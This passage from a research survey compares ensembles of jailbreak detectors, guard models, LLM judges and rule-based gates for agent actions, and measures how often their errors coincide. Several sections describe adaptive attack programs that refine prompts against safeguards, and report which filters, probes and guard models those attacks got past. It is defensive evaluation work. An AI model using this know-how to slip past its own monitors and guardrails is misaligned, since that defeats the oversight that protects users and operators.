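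Others responded by trying to make the combined defences differ more from one another. *ATHENA* (2020) argued that two or three defences are too few to handle every kind of attack, and proposed combining many weak ones. Each is a classifier trained on images transformed in a different way, and a rule such as a majority vote combines their outputs. Adaptive diversity promoting instead trains several networks together and penalises them for making similar predictions, in the hope that an image that fools one won't fool the rest. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) defeated it with attacks designed for it. The paper also warns that testers can easily make mistakes when attacking several networks as one, but that a simple method often works once someone finds it. A combination may therefore look robust only because its testers attacked it badly.

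Diversity has a better chance against an attacker who can't see inside the system. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) explains that such an attacker can train a substitute model, find images that fool it, and hope that they also fool the real system. This method should fail if diverse training stops attacks from carrying over between networks. People who attack commercial language models usually can't read the model's parameters or the detectors' scores. They also have to change words instead of making tiny adjustments to pixels, and the altered prompt must still get a useful answer. The results from He and colleagues therefore show that a stack can fail completely against a well-informed attacker, but not how much work it would take to defeat one that protects a language model.

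The antivirus and image results are compatible because the antivirus tests measured misses on existing attacks, while the image tests measured whether an attacker could create new ones. An operator who mostly sees jailbreaks copied from other people is closer to the antivirus case, where a well-chosen second detector can remove most of the remaining misses. If an attacker can keep testing prompts on the whole stack, the antivirus figure is little evidence of safety until researchers have attacked the whole stack too. In both situations, detectors may also fail together more often than expected. Knight and Leveson's programs did so ten times as often as expected, even though nobody was attacking them.

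## Benchmark studies: ensembles against single guard models on fixed attack sets

A few studies have compared combined detectors with single ones on the same fixed set of prompts. They reach different conclusions, largely because they use different test setups. The result can depend on which single detector the ensemble is compared with, whether both flag the same share of harmless prompts, and whether the test attacks resemble those the detectors were trained on.

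Most of these studies report an F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms in one number. It is twice the number of attacks caught, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the misses and the false alarms. A perfect detector scores 1. The detector in the first example, which caught 80 attacks, missed 20 and raised 100 false alarms, would score 160/280, or 0.57.

### Small classifiers trained on different attacks

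The best ensemble result comes from BAGEL, which Hassan and colleagues built from Prompt Guard 2, Meta's 86-million-parameter classifier for malicious prompts. They trained a separate copy of Prompt Guard on each of nine public collections, which total 839,140 prompts. A router predicts which collection a new prompt resembles from surface features such as its length and its share of digits and capital letters. BAGEL then runs the matching copy and four others chosen at random, and averages their scores.

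| Detector | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL, five of nine copies | 9.5% | 6.6% | 0.922 |
| ToxicDetector | 4.5% | 32.6% | 0.847 |
| Perspective API | 56.9% | 6.8% | 0.642 |
| ShieldGemma, 2 billion parameters | 62.4% | 3.8% | 0.534 |
| LastLayer | 59.8% | 17.1% | 0.519 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 88.1% | 2.4% | 0.208 |

BAGEL missed about a sixth as many attacks as Perspective and flagged almost the same share of harmless prompts. But Perspective is a Google tool that scores comments for toxicity, and many jailbreaks are polite. Hassan and colleagues tested only the smallest version of ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, although versions with 9 and 27 billion parameters exist. They did not test a capable general model.

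BAGEL also had an advantage because the test prompts were a held-back fifth of the same nine collections its members were trained on. Two of the collections supply 85% of the prompts, so the overall score mostly reflects performance on those two. The study did not test a single copy of Prompt Guard trained on all nine collections, which would need a fifth of BAGEL's computation. Without that comparison, it is impossible to tell how much of BAGEL's lead came from combining detectors and how much from training on data from the same sources as the test.

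*MoJE* (Cornacchia, Zizzo and colleagues, 2024) compared an ensemble of four simple classifiers with a single classifier built from decision trees and trained on all the data. Each of the four was trained on word counts to separate one collection of attacks from harmless prompts. The ensemble flagged a prompt if any of them gave it at least a 50% probability of being an attack. It caught 90.4% of the attacks, and the single classifier caught 88.0%. Judging by the reported rates, the ensemble caught about 13 more attacks out of some 530 and raised about three more false alarms.

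Both were far ahead of the first version of Llama Guard, which caught 36% of the same attacks. Most of the ensemble's lead over Llama Guard therefore came from training on matching data, since a single classifier with that training did nearly as well. The lead disappeared when Cornacchia and colleagues tried three collections that MoJE had not trained on:

| Attack collection | MoJE, original four members | Llama Guard | MoJE with three new members |
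|---|---|---|---|
| AART | 7.1% caught | 84.0% | 94.0% |
| AttaQ | 0% | 84.6% | 60.4% |
| XSTest | 0% | 78.2% | 47.3% |

The last column shows MoJE's results after it gained a new member trained on each new collection. MoJE then beat Llama Guard on one collection but still lost on the other two. On XSTest, which also contains harmless prompts that look dangerous, both systems flagged 8.6% of the harmless ones, so Llama Guard's lead there did not come from a lower threshold for flagging prompts.

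Adding members to a system like this is easy because the developer trains one small classifier on the new attacks and leaves the others unchanged. BAGEL's F1 stayed between 0.92 and 0.97 as it grew from three members to nine. However, Hassan and colleagues added each collection to the test only after a member had trained on it. Their result shows that BAGEL can learn new attacks without forgetting old ones, but not how it performs before anyone has collected examples of a new attack. MoJE's near-zero scores on AttaQ and XSTest suggest that detection could be poor until then.

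### Votes among language-model judges

General models used as judges need no training on particular attacks, so they avoid some of this problem. In *HeteroGuard*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether a committee of different small judges does better than a committee of identical ones. They put 5,000 prompts to five models and had the judges label the responses as harmful or harmless. They formed all 20 possible groups of three from six judges, each with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters, and took a majority vote in each group. They mainly compared these groups with a committee of three copies of Llama 3.1 8B, which could disagree only because of randomness in text generation.

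This table gives the share of harmful responses caught, followed by the share of harmless responses flagged. The figures for mixed judges are medians over the 20 groups.

| Model that wrote the responses | Mixed judges | Three copies of Llama |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 43.6% / 3.5% | 49.6% / 5.4% |
| GLM-4-32B | 41.4% / 4.7% | 51.4% / 6.4% |
| phi-4 | 21.6% / 2.9% | 30.6% / 3.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.5% / 10.8% | 37.9% / 4.8% |
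| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.2% / 12.9% | 36.6% / 4.8% |

Chen and colleagues emphasise that the mixed committees raised fewer false alarms on the two GLM models. But in every row, the committee that caught more harmful responses also flagged more harmless ones, so the difference may mostly reflect a different threshold. The false-alarm rates are closest for phi-4, where the three copies caught clearly more harmful responses. The copies also had the higher F1 for three of the five models.

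This is weak evidence against diversity, because Chen and colleagues tested three copies of only one judge, Llama, which may be better at the task than most of the other five. An operator would also choose a good group of three rather than a median one. The study also doesn't show whether a committee beats one strong judge. The strongest model, Qwen3-235B, supplied the labels that counted as correct, so it would have scored perfectly by definition.

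Responses with more votes against them were still more likely to be harmful, and the probability rose sharply between one vote and two. Chen and colleagues suggest logging a response that gets one vote, sending one with two votes to a stronger reviewer, and taking the strictest action when all three judges agree. They describe HeteroGuard as a way to decide what needs attention first, not as a complete guardrail. That description is fair, because its typical committee caught between 22% and 68% of harmful responses.

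*Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026), a study from Singapore's government technology agency, gave ensembles a harder test. It used larger general models as judges. Each judge had instructions to ignore any fictional or academic framing, work out what the user was really asking for, and criticise its own draft verdict before deciding. The test set had 770 harmless prompts from public-service chatbots, including commands that look like attacks, and 159 attacks that a program wrote by repeatedly refining them against the chatbots.

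The ensembles added up the judges' scores with different weights. Le and colleagues chose the weights and the threshold on four fifths of the prompts and tested on the rest, in rotation. These are the best results for each size of ensemble:

| Judges | F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.880 |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini | 0.896 |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.901 |
| The same three and Gemini 3 Flash | 0.899 |

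The improvement from one judge to three amounts to roughly seven fewer mistakes on 929 prompts. This probably overstates the gain, because the trio was the best of ten possible trios on the same test. Most additions lowered the score. Six of the ten pairs scored below their better member, seven of the ten trios scored below the best pair they contained, and all five groups of four scored below the best trio they contained.

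Le and colleagues attribute the declines to conflicting signals from the judges, but the small number of attacks may be just as important. Each extra judge adds a weight to fit, and there were only about 127 attacks to fit them on. With more data, the procedure should give an unhelpful judge very little weight, so adding one would do less damage.

The choice of ensemble members mattered more than their individual scores. Adding Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the weakest judge, to the best pair raised F1 by 0.0025, while adding the stronger Gemini 3 Flash lowered it by 0.0079. This fits the pattern among solvers, where one that performs poorly alone can still add a lot to a portfolio, but these differences amount to one to three prompts.

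Le and colleagues deployed a single judge in the agency's chatbots, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.844 and took 1.5 seconds per prompt, compared with 4 seconds for GPT-5.1. Judges can run in parallel, but the operator must still wait for the slowest one. Le and colleagues recommend the pair of GPT models for labelling data offline, where speed matters less.

Another small result favours voting. An online summary of *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* describes a vote among GPT-4o, Grok 2 and Gemini 2.5 on 100 prompts. The vote caught 94% of the harmful prompts, compared with 90% for the best single model, and raised fewer false alarms than two of the three models. If half of the prompts were harmful, the difference in catches is two prompts.

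### One general model against specialised products

The main experiment in *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* shows why any such comparison should include a general model. In early 2025, researchers at the French nonprofit CeSIA told several general models to answer 1 if a prompt was harmful and 0 if it was not. They compared the results with those of five specialised products, using 990 plain prompts and more than 5,000 disguised ones. Half of a system's score depended on avoiding false alarms and half on catching harmful prompts.

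GPT-4 came first with 0.926 out of 1. It caught about 87% of both plain and disguised harmful prompts and flagged 1.5% of harmless ones. The highest-scoring product, NVIDIA's NeMo, scored 0.820 and flagged 18.9% of harmless prompts. NeMo was also a general model, the older GPT-3.5, with a more elaborate prompt. GPT-4 may have had a slight advantage because the researchers used it for the first round of labelling, before people reviewed the harmful and borderline prompts.

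The specialised products varied widely in what they caught. LLM Guard did well on some sophisticated jailbreaks but caught no plainly harmful requests in nine of 11 categories. Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught 70% of plain requests about chemical, biological and similar weapons, and 80% of those about malware. The two might have done much better together than their separate scores suggest, but the study did not test them as a pair.

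Letting LLM Guard block prompts on its own would have added no false positives to this test's score, because it flagged none of the ordinary harmless prompts. But the score excluded harmless questions placed in jailbreak templates, and the researchers report that most of the specialised products flagged anything in a familiar template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe.

BELLS-O, the 2026 successor to this benchmark, gave specialised detectors a much better result on some tasks. These are some of the leading systems that Waibl and colleagues tested:

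| Task | Specialised detector | General model |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful requests | Qwen3Guard 8B: 94.9% caught, 0.0% false alarms | gpt-oss-120b: 93.5% caught, 0.3% false alarms |
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard: 95.3% caught, 81.9% false alarms | GPT-5.2: 90.5% caught, 15.9% false alarms |
| Prompt injection | PIGuard: 92.1% caught, 0.3% false alarms | None caught more than 69.2% |

Qwen3Guard was also about four times as fast as gpt-oss-120b. Waibl and colleagues did not test any combinations, though their table suggests a portfolio with one detector for each task. They asked the general models to look for harm, not injected instructions, so a different prompt might narrow the gap on injection. Every dedicated jailbreak detector flagged, on average, more than a quarter of the harmless prompts in the jailbreak tests.

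Newer and larger general models usually improved at detecting jailbreaks by raising fewer false alarms rather than catching more attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 76.6% of attacks and flagged 25.6% of harmless prompts, while its successor, Sonnet 4.6, caught 77.7% and flagged 14.4%. Fewer false alarms from one model could help a portfolio as much as a single detector, because the other members can then raise more before the portfolio exceeds its limit.

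### Which defences add to each other

Adding a second defence may help a system tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may just make the system refuse more of both. *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separated these effects by measuring how each defence changed the probability that LLaVA-1.5, a model that accepts images and text, would refuse harmful and harmless queries. The defences were changes to the model, its instructions or its input, not external detectors.

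Safety reminders and extra safety training mostly raised refusals of both harmful and harmless queries. Rewriting the query, for example by replacing an image with a caption or first analysing the user's intention, tended to widen the gap between the two refusal rates. Adding random noise had little effect.

Without any defence, the smaller version of the model resisted 14% of the harmful queries in one set and answered 97% of the harmless ones. After training on safety examples, it resisted 50% of the harmful queries but answered only 88% of the harmless ones. With the intention analysis instead, it resisted 20% and answered 99%.

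The same distinction predicted how combinations behaved. Pairing a safety reminder with safety training made the model safer but even less helpful. Combining several ways of rewriting the query made the model more willing to answer harmless queries. The best balance came from pairing a rewriting method with a safety reminder or safety training, which raised refusals of harmful queries without raising refusals of harmless ones.

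Adding a second guard model may catch more attacks only because the pair blocks more prompts overall. An operator can test this by setting the first model's threshold so that it alone flags the same share of harmless prompts as the pair, then comparing how many attacks each catches. None of the ensemble studies here reports this comparison.

### How the test can pick the winner

Rankings by F1 score can change with the share of attacks in the test. The figures for BAGEL imply that about half of its test prompts were malicious. If only 1 prompt in 100 were malicious, the same miss and false-alarm rates would give BAGEL an F1 of about 0.21 instead of 0.92. It would still come first, but ToxicDetector would fall from second place to fifth out of six, because its false alarms would far outnumber the attacks it caught. Attacks made up 17% of the Singapore test, which is also far more than most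 operators would see. A judge that catches slightly fewer attacks but raises far fewer false alarms could therefore be better in practice than its F1 suggests.

The source of the test prompts can also favour one detector. In the first run of BELLS-O, a small Mistral model won by a wide margin, catching about 97% of harmful prompts. Waibl and colleagues suspected bias because another Mistral model had written some of the prompts. After a different model paraphrased those prompts, the winner's detection rate fell to 94%, while the other systems' rates changed little. They concluded that the winner had been detecting traces of Mistral models' writing style.

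Combining judges in the Singapore study improved results by less than three percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the attacks, and the best pair of judges were both OpenAI models. That may be a coincidence, and a test with attacks from several sources would show whether it is. HeteroGuard has a similar weakness, since a Qwen model supplied the labels and another Qwen model was one of the six judges.

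A fairer test would train one classifier and one ensemble on the same attacks, with the same total computation. It would set both to flag the same share of real harmless traffic, then test them on entire datasets left out of training for both. *SoK* also recommends measuring added delay and memory use alongside security and false alarms. MoJE's single classifier meets the first condition fairly well, and the Singapore study has realistic harmless prompts, but no study here meets all the conditions.

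It would also help if researchers published each detector's verdict on each prompt. The best trio in Singapore still made nearly 30 mistakes, and its F1 score doesn't show how many were shared by all three judges. If most were shared, a fourth judge of the same kind would probably make them too, but if few were, a better rule for combining the three verdicts might fix many of the mistakes without another judge.

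## Measurements of shared errors on the same inputs

When researchers record every detector's verdict on every case, they can count the cases that all the detectors miss instead of estimating the number from separate tests. Yang did this in October 2026 for a stack of text rules and language-model judges. These detectors are gates that check an agent's proposed actions, not jailbreak filters. Each gate returns "allow", "warn", "block" or "review", where "review" sends the action to a human. An action that should be blocked might delete a company's database or publish a password.

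The test set contains 1,119 actions written as test cases, of which 560 have the correct answer "block", 379 "allow" and 180 "warn". Yang counts misses only on the 560 dangerous actions. Nobody changed these actions in response to the gates, whereas Alotaibi and Ahmed measured the same kind of correlation under an adaptive attack.

### Text rules and language-model judges

Yang's stack has one layer of 174 text rules that look for patterns in the action without using a language model, and four judges: GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Yang hid the human-written description of each action from the judges because many descriptions named the threat. On one collection of 189 actions, showing the descriptions to a fifth judge, from DeepSeek, cut its misses from five to none.

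The rule layer missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, about 1.4% of the actions would get past both. The measured figure was 1.3%, or 7 of the 560 actions. For two judges that each missed 10.5%, independent misses would let 1.1% of the actions past both, but 5.2%, or 29 actions, got past both.

Those figures count "review" as a catch. Under a stricter score, where only "block" counts, the contrast is similar:

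| Stack | Dangerous actions that every member missed | Equivalent independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 27 to 53 | 1.22 to 1.44 |
| All four judges | 19 | 1.65 |
| Rules and one judge | 7 to 14 | 1.86 to 2.09 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2 | 2.77 |

The rules and any one judge used together missed fewer dangerous actions than all four judges used together. The correlation between misses (φ) was between 0.33 and 0.60 for every pair of judges, and close to zero between the rules and each judge.

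Using judges from different companies had no clear advantage. GPT-5.5 paired with a Claude model was worth 1.34 to 1.44 layers, slightly more than the 1.22 to 1.32 for two Claude models. But the GPT-5.5 verdicts came from an older collection with no record of the exact model version, and GPT-5.5 answered "review" unusually often, so the difference may not come from mixing companies. The DeepSeek judge, which Yang tested on two of the three collections with full records, was worth only 1.26 to 1.34 layers when paired with any of the other four judges.

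The rules also raised 17 false alarms on 246 harmless actions from the same two collections. Each of the four main judges raised at most one of the same false alarms, so adding the rules to one of these judges under a veto rule would block at least 16 more harmless actions, or 6.5% of the total. The comparison of misses may overstate the rules' advantage because it doesn't hold false alarms equal.

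### What each addition caught

Yang also measured what a new layer adds to a stack of three judges. There are four ways to choose three judges from four. For each trio, Yang counted the dangerous actions that all three judges missed and the new layer caught, then added up the four counts. These are the results under the stricter score:

| Added layer | Share it misses alone | Further catches, summed over four trios |
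|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rule layer with a pack of extra cloud rules | 11.1% | 86 |
| The fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| A blocklist of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The totals count an action more than once if several trios missed it. Per trio, the rule layer caught about 21 more actions and the fourth judge caught between 5 and 6, even though the two missed similar shares when tested alone.

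The extra cloud rules cut the rule layer's misses by 20% but added no catches to the stack. On the collection where the new rules had most of their effect, all four judges had already caught every dangerous action the rules picked up. The crude blocklist, which missed six in seven dangerous actions, added nine catches. Yang warns against concluding from one rule pack that extra rules are always redundant.

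### When a detector sends the case to a human

GPT-5.5 answered "review" for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, while the other gates did so for 2 to 17. If "review" counts as a catch, GPT-5.5 missed only 1.4% of dangerous actions and was easily the best judge. If it doesn't, GPT-5.5 missed 9.8%, only slightly less than Claude Opus at 10.9%.

Whether "review" counts as a catch also affects how a fourth judge compares with the rule layer. Under the looser score, which counts it, the rule layer's total falls from 86 to 31, against 21 for the fourth judge. All 21 come from adding GPT-5.5 to the three Claude judges, and 8 of them are requests for human review. In a set of verdicts from earlier Claude models, the rule layer led 68 to 21 under the stricter score but trailed 20 to 22 under the looser one. Yang found five conclusions that changed with the scoring, and each time the looser score favoured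 GPT-5.5.

Which score is right depends on whether a human promptly checks each escalated action before it runs. If so, "review" can stop the action, but the stack gains nothing from the escalation if nobody is there to check. Yang had no data on human reviewers and so reports both scores. The same question arises for jailbreak detectors that refer a conversation to a reviewer, because the harmful answer may reach the user before the reviewer reads it.

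### How far the contrast holds

Yang's data don't establish that the rules and the judges fail independently. Finding no correlation doesn't rule one out, especially when a pair has only 7 to 14 joint misses. Yang therefore decided before computing the test that, to pass, a judge's miss should at most double or halve the odds that the rules miss the same action. None of the four pairs passed. For the rules and GPT-5.5, the data were compatible with anything from about a third to ten times the usual odds.

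The rules also had an advantage on two of the three collections, because their developers had tuned them on the first and added a rule whenever an action in the second exposed a gap. The rules missed only about 6% of the dangerous actions in each of these two. The third collection covered cloud accounts, databases and other areas that the standard rules were not written for, and the rules missed 46 of its 87 dangerous actions (52.9%).

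This changed which pairs were best. Under the stricter score, a rule layer and a judge beat two judges in all 12 of Yang's comparisons on the second collection, but in only one of 12 on the third. A layer that misses half of all dangerous actions can catch only about half of what its partner misses, even if the two fail independently. An operator facing a new kind of attack should expect results closer to those on the third collection.

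Yang also tested the gates on 558 risky shell scripts from another team's benchmark. Every gate missed most of them under the stricter score. Overlap between misses was measured on a scale where 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence. The rules paired with a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 on the original collections, and two judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. The rules still complemented a judge better than a second judge did, but by a much smaller margin. The benchmark contains only dangerous scripts, so it can't show how many false alarms the gates would raise.

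It is unclear why the judges miss the same actions. Some actions may be hard for any detector, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, or the judges may share a weakness. Yang estimated that difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the judges' extra joint misses, depending on the scoring and on which other gates he used to measure difficulty. The evidence went against one possible shared weakness, being fooled by encoded or indirect commands. The judges missed these commands together less often than plain ones, although there were few such cases.

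The overlap between judges was much more stable than their individual miss rates. When "review" counted as a catch, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 dangerous actions and the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21. Yet when Yang repeated the tests with older Claude models, two judges were still worth only 1.20 to 1.37 layers, and the rules with one judge were worth 1.88 to 2.18. The older Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches that Yang sent to Opus 5, and usually only the log of which model had responded showed the change. Without such a log, an operator may measure a different stack from the intended one.

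### Nine judges and about two independent votes

The nine judges in Kohli's May 2026 panel came from seven model families, but their votes were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent votes. Their main task was language inference, not misuse detection. They decided whether the second of two sentences followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the most common label counted as correct.

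Kohli repeated the test on a second collection of sentences, on a task of choosing the likelier explanation for a situation, and on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two chatbot responses. Each test had 1,000 items:

| Task | Majority vote of nine judges | Best single judge | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language inference, first collection | 72.0% | 71.8% | 2.18 |
| Language inference, second collection | 77.7% | 84.2% | 2.35 |
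| Choosing an explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% | 2.48 |
| Choosing a response | 92.7% | 95.5% | 1.99 |

The best judge matched the panel on the first task and beat it on the other three. The comparison slightly favours the single judge, since identifying the best one requires labelled examples. But some judges also made the panel worse. On the first task, removing any one of six judges improved the vote.

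All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items in the first collection, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of these errors are arguable, because 36 of the 51 items came from the third on which people disagreed most. But ambiguity can't fully explain the shared errors, because on the 179 items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

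At least one judge was right on the other 94.9% of items, while the best single judge had an accuracy of 71.8%. This is the gap between the single best solver and the virtual best solver. A majority vote could not identify which judge was right. Kohli tried weighting the judges by accuracy and estimating their error rates from their patterns of agreement, but neither method closed much of the gap. A veto would avoid this problem but cause more false alarms.

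Choosing judges from different companies did not make their errors independent here either. The three most correlated pairs all combined judges from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, with a φ of 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised their average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

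Adding more judges barely helped. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 judges on the same three kinds of inference task and found between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. Choosing the members better helped a little. When Li and colleagues took panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members with judges ranked 15th or lower, the new panels made more varied errors and were 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate. As with solvers, the strongest judges were partly redundant, and weaker ones could add more.

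A panel can beat its best member even when it has few effective votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling data for online shopping, used 21 combinations of judge and prompt that were equivalent to about 2.6 votes, and the panel beat every individual judge. Errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a model from a new family added more than another prompt for a model already on the panel. The effective vote count measures how much the judges' errors overlap, but whether a panel beats its best judge also depends on how much better that judge is than the rest.

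### Errors shared across model developers

Both studies test particular panels, but similar overlaps appear across hundreds of models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses public multiple-choice answers from 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

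Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed on more errors. More accurate models also agreed on more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

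These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They don't measure how often both are wrong, so they can't serve as estimates of φ for detectors. When two detectors both miss an attack, they always give the same wrong answer, because both call it harmless. The results are more useful as evidence that apparently separate models have learned similar things, which makes correlated misses more plausible.

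*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how similar two models are after adjusting for the agreement expected from their accuracy. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will match on 82% by chance. If they match on 91%, which is halfway between 82% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities that models give to each answer, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

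Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more capable models made more similar mistakes. If this also holds for judging harm, replacing every guard model in a stack with a stronger one could lower each model's miss rate but make their misses more correlated. The share of harmful inputs that all the models miss could still fall, but by less than the individual improvements suggest.

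They also found that judges gave higher scores to answers from models similar to themselves, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. The judges marked answers as right or wrong, not harmful or harmless. A response detector built from the same model it protects might be similarly lenient, but this experiment didn't test that.

### Changing the family or the type of detector

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana's *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found in November that lower correlation may not reduce joint errors by much. They asked 15 open models whether claims were true, and recorded both the models' written answers and the verdicts of probes reading their activations. The relevant error was two detectors accepting the same false claim, which corresponds to both passing the same attack.

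With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type, the correlation also fell, but joint errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. In the formula for the joint miss rate, the correlation affects only the second term, which accounted for about half of the joint errors. Cutting the correlation by just over a quarter could therefore remove only about one joint error in seven. Differences in accuracy mattered more, and the joint error rate ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs.

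Pairs of probes had fewer joint errors than pairs of written answers (9.1% compared with 13.3%), but only because probes were more accurate. Their errors were about equally correlated, at 0.28 for probes and 0.25 for written answers, so reading activations doesn't by itself make two detectors fail on different inputs. Each pair contained two detectors of the same type, and a probe combined with a text classifier, as in Anthropic's system, could behave differently.

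Gorbett and colleagues also devised a way to find some shared errors without labels. They gave the models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two detectors each accept both claims, they must share an error. The method can't find cases where both detectors confidently choose the wrong claim. It would also be hard to apply to misuse detection, because most harmful requests have no exact harmless opposite.

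Changing the form of a model's output may not do much to reduce shared errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared general models with "decision models", which return only a probability for each permitted answer. Both graded essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria. When one decision model, Jev, made its most confident errors, the general models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. For a second decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

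The shared errors left little for a cascade to correct. Rao and Callison-Burch let a decision model settle the cases where it was confident and sent the rest to a general model. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, the cascade was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. It saved money because the general models cost 16 to 357 times as much as a decision model. Some of the shared errors may be differences in convention, such as the models applying a criterion more strictly than the human graders did.

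Unlike all these detectors, Yang's rules use no language model, which may be why their misses overlapped so little with the judges'. But Yang tested only one set of rules, mostly on familiar cases, and did not test anything between text patterns and general chat models, such as a small classifier trained for the task.

Correlations between pairs of models also failed to predict how often a large group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models the same 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlation of every pair predicted 2.3%. The gap was absent for pairs and grew with the number of models, as it would if almost every model failed on the same few problems. The exact ratio of observed to predicted failures is uncertain because there were only 17 joint failures, but the correlations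 also predicted too few joint failures on competitive programming problems.

The question format also changed the result. When the models chose from a list of answers to 79 science questions, they almost never all failed on the same question. When they had to write their own answers to the same questions, they all failed on 10. Each model in a large panel has a chance to guess correctly from a list, so multiple-choice tests can make the panel look safer than it is.

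Chen also tested whether diversity helps when the models are similarly accurate. Three such models beat three answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 percentage points on one set of questions. On a second set, where the models' errors were more correlated, the advantage was smaller and not statistically significant. When Chen formed all 455 trios from 15 models without matching their accuracy, majority voting did worse on average than the best model in the trio, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one.

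## Controlled attacks on a seven-layer stack

The tests of Yang's gates and Kohli's judges used inputs that nobody had changed to get past them. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards, first one at a time and then together, with a program that adapts its prompts to the defences. One guard model stopped nearly all the attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed could not detect any extra protection from the other six, but adding them made the system refuse most harmless requests.

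*Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble* (Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues, 2026) exists in two versions with different results. The August version reported failure correlations of 0.30 to 0.75 across fifteen pairs of safeguards, the range Yang cites. But its attacks on different safeguards shared a stream of random numbers, so two safeguards that blocked nothing could face exactly the same search and have matching results for that reason alone. The current version, from November, replaces those figures. It gives every search its own random numbers, runs the experiment three times and adds a control.

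### Seven safeguards and an adaptive attack

The main target was Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023 with weak safety training. Alotaibi and Ahmed took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. For each request, the attack program wrote prompts, tried them on the protected model and refined the most promising ones. It could tell whether a safeguard had blocked a prompt and how close the model had come to complying, which is more than someone attacking a commercial service can usually see. A separate language model then judged whether the final response was harmful. Three runs gave 300 attempts against each safeguard:

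| Safeguard | What it does | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks improbable text | 72% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly filter | Blocks text with unusual word fragments | 74% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | Reads activations early in the model | 75% | 15% |
| Middle-layer probe | Reads activations halfway through | 73% | 26% |
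| Refusal prompt | Adds text that primes the model to refuse | 75% | 39% |
| SmoothLLM | Takes a vote over altered copies of the prompt | 65% | 20% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Guard model with 8 billion parameters | 3% | 26% |

Five of the safeguards made no detectable difference. SmoothLLM helped a little. The guard model cut attack success from 74% to 3%, though a second attack method in the same study got past it more often.

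Some weak safeguards did well against other attacks. The likelihood filter blocked every prompt with a gibberish ending, compared with 98% for the guard model, but none of the fluent prompts the program wrote. The middle-layer probe blocked 89% of harmful requests in plain wording but none of the adapted versions. A developer who tested only gibberish endings might have chosen the likelihood filter over the guard model, especially because the filter refused fewer harmless prompts.

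The language model that judged the responses changed its verdict about 5% of the time when it judged the same response twice, so Alotaibi and Ahmed used the majority of five judgments. It also declined to judge 240 of the 8,003 responses. A second model judged 167 of these to be harmful, so counting them all as failed attacks would have made most of the safeguards look 7 to 9 percentage points better than they were. One of the researchers labelled 618 responses, mostly difficult ones, without seeing the models' verdicts, and found more of them harmful than the models had. Using those labels raised attack success by up to 6 points per safeguard. Errors of this size matter when comparing the weak safeguards with each other, but they could not explain the gap between 74% and 3%.

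### Three ways to measure shared failure

The study separates three quantities that are easy to confuse. Researchers can:

1. attack each safeguard separately and count the requests that get past both;
2. send the same prompts to both safeguards and count the prompts that get past both;
3. attack the assembled stack and count the requests that get through.

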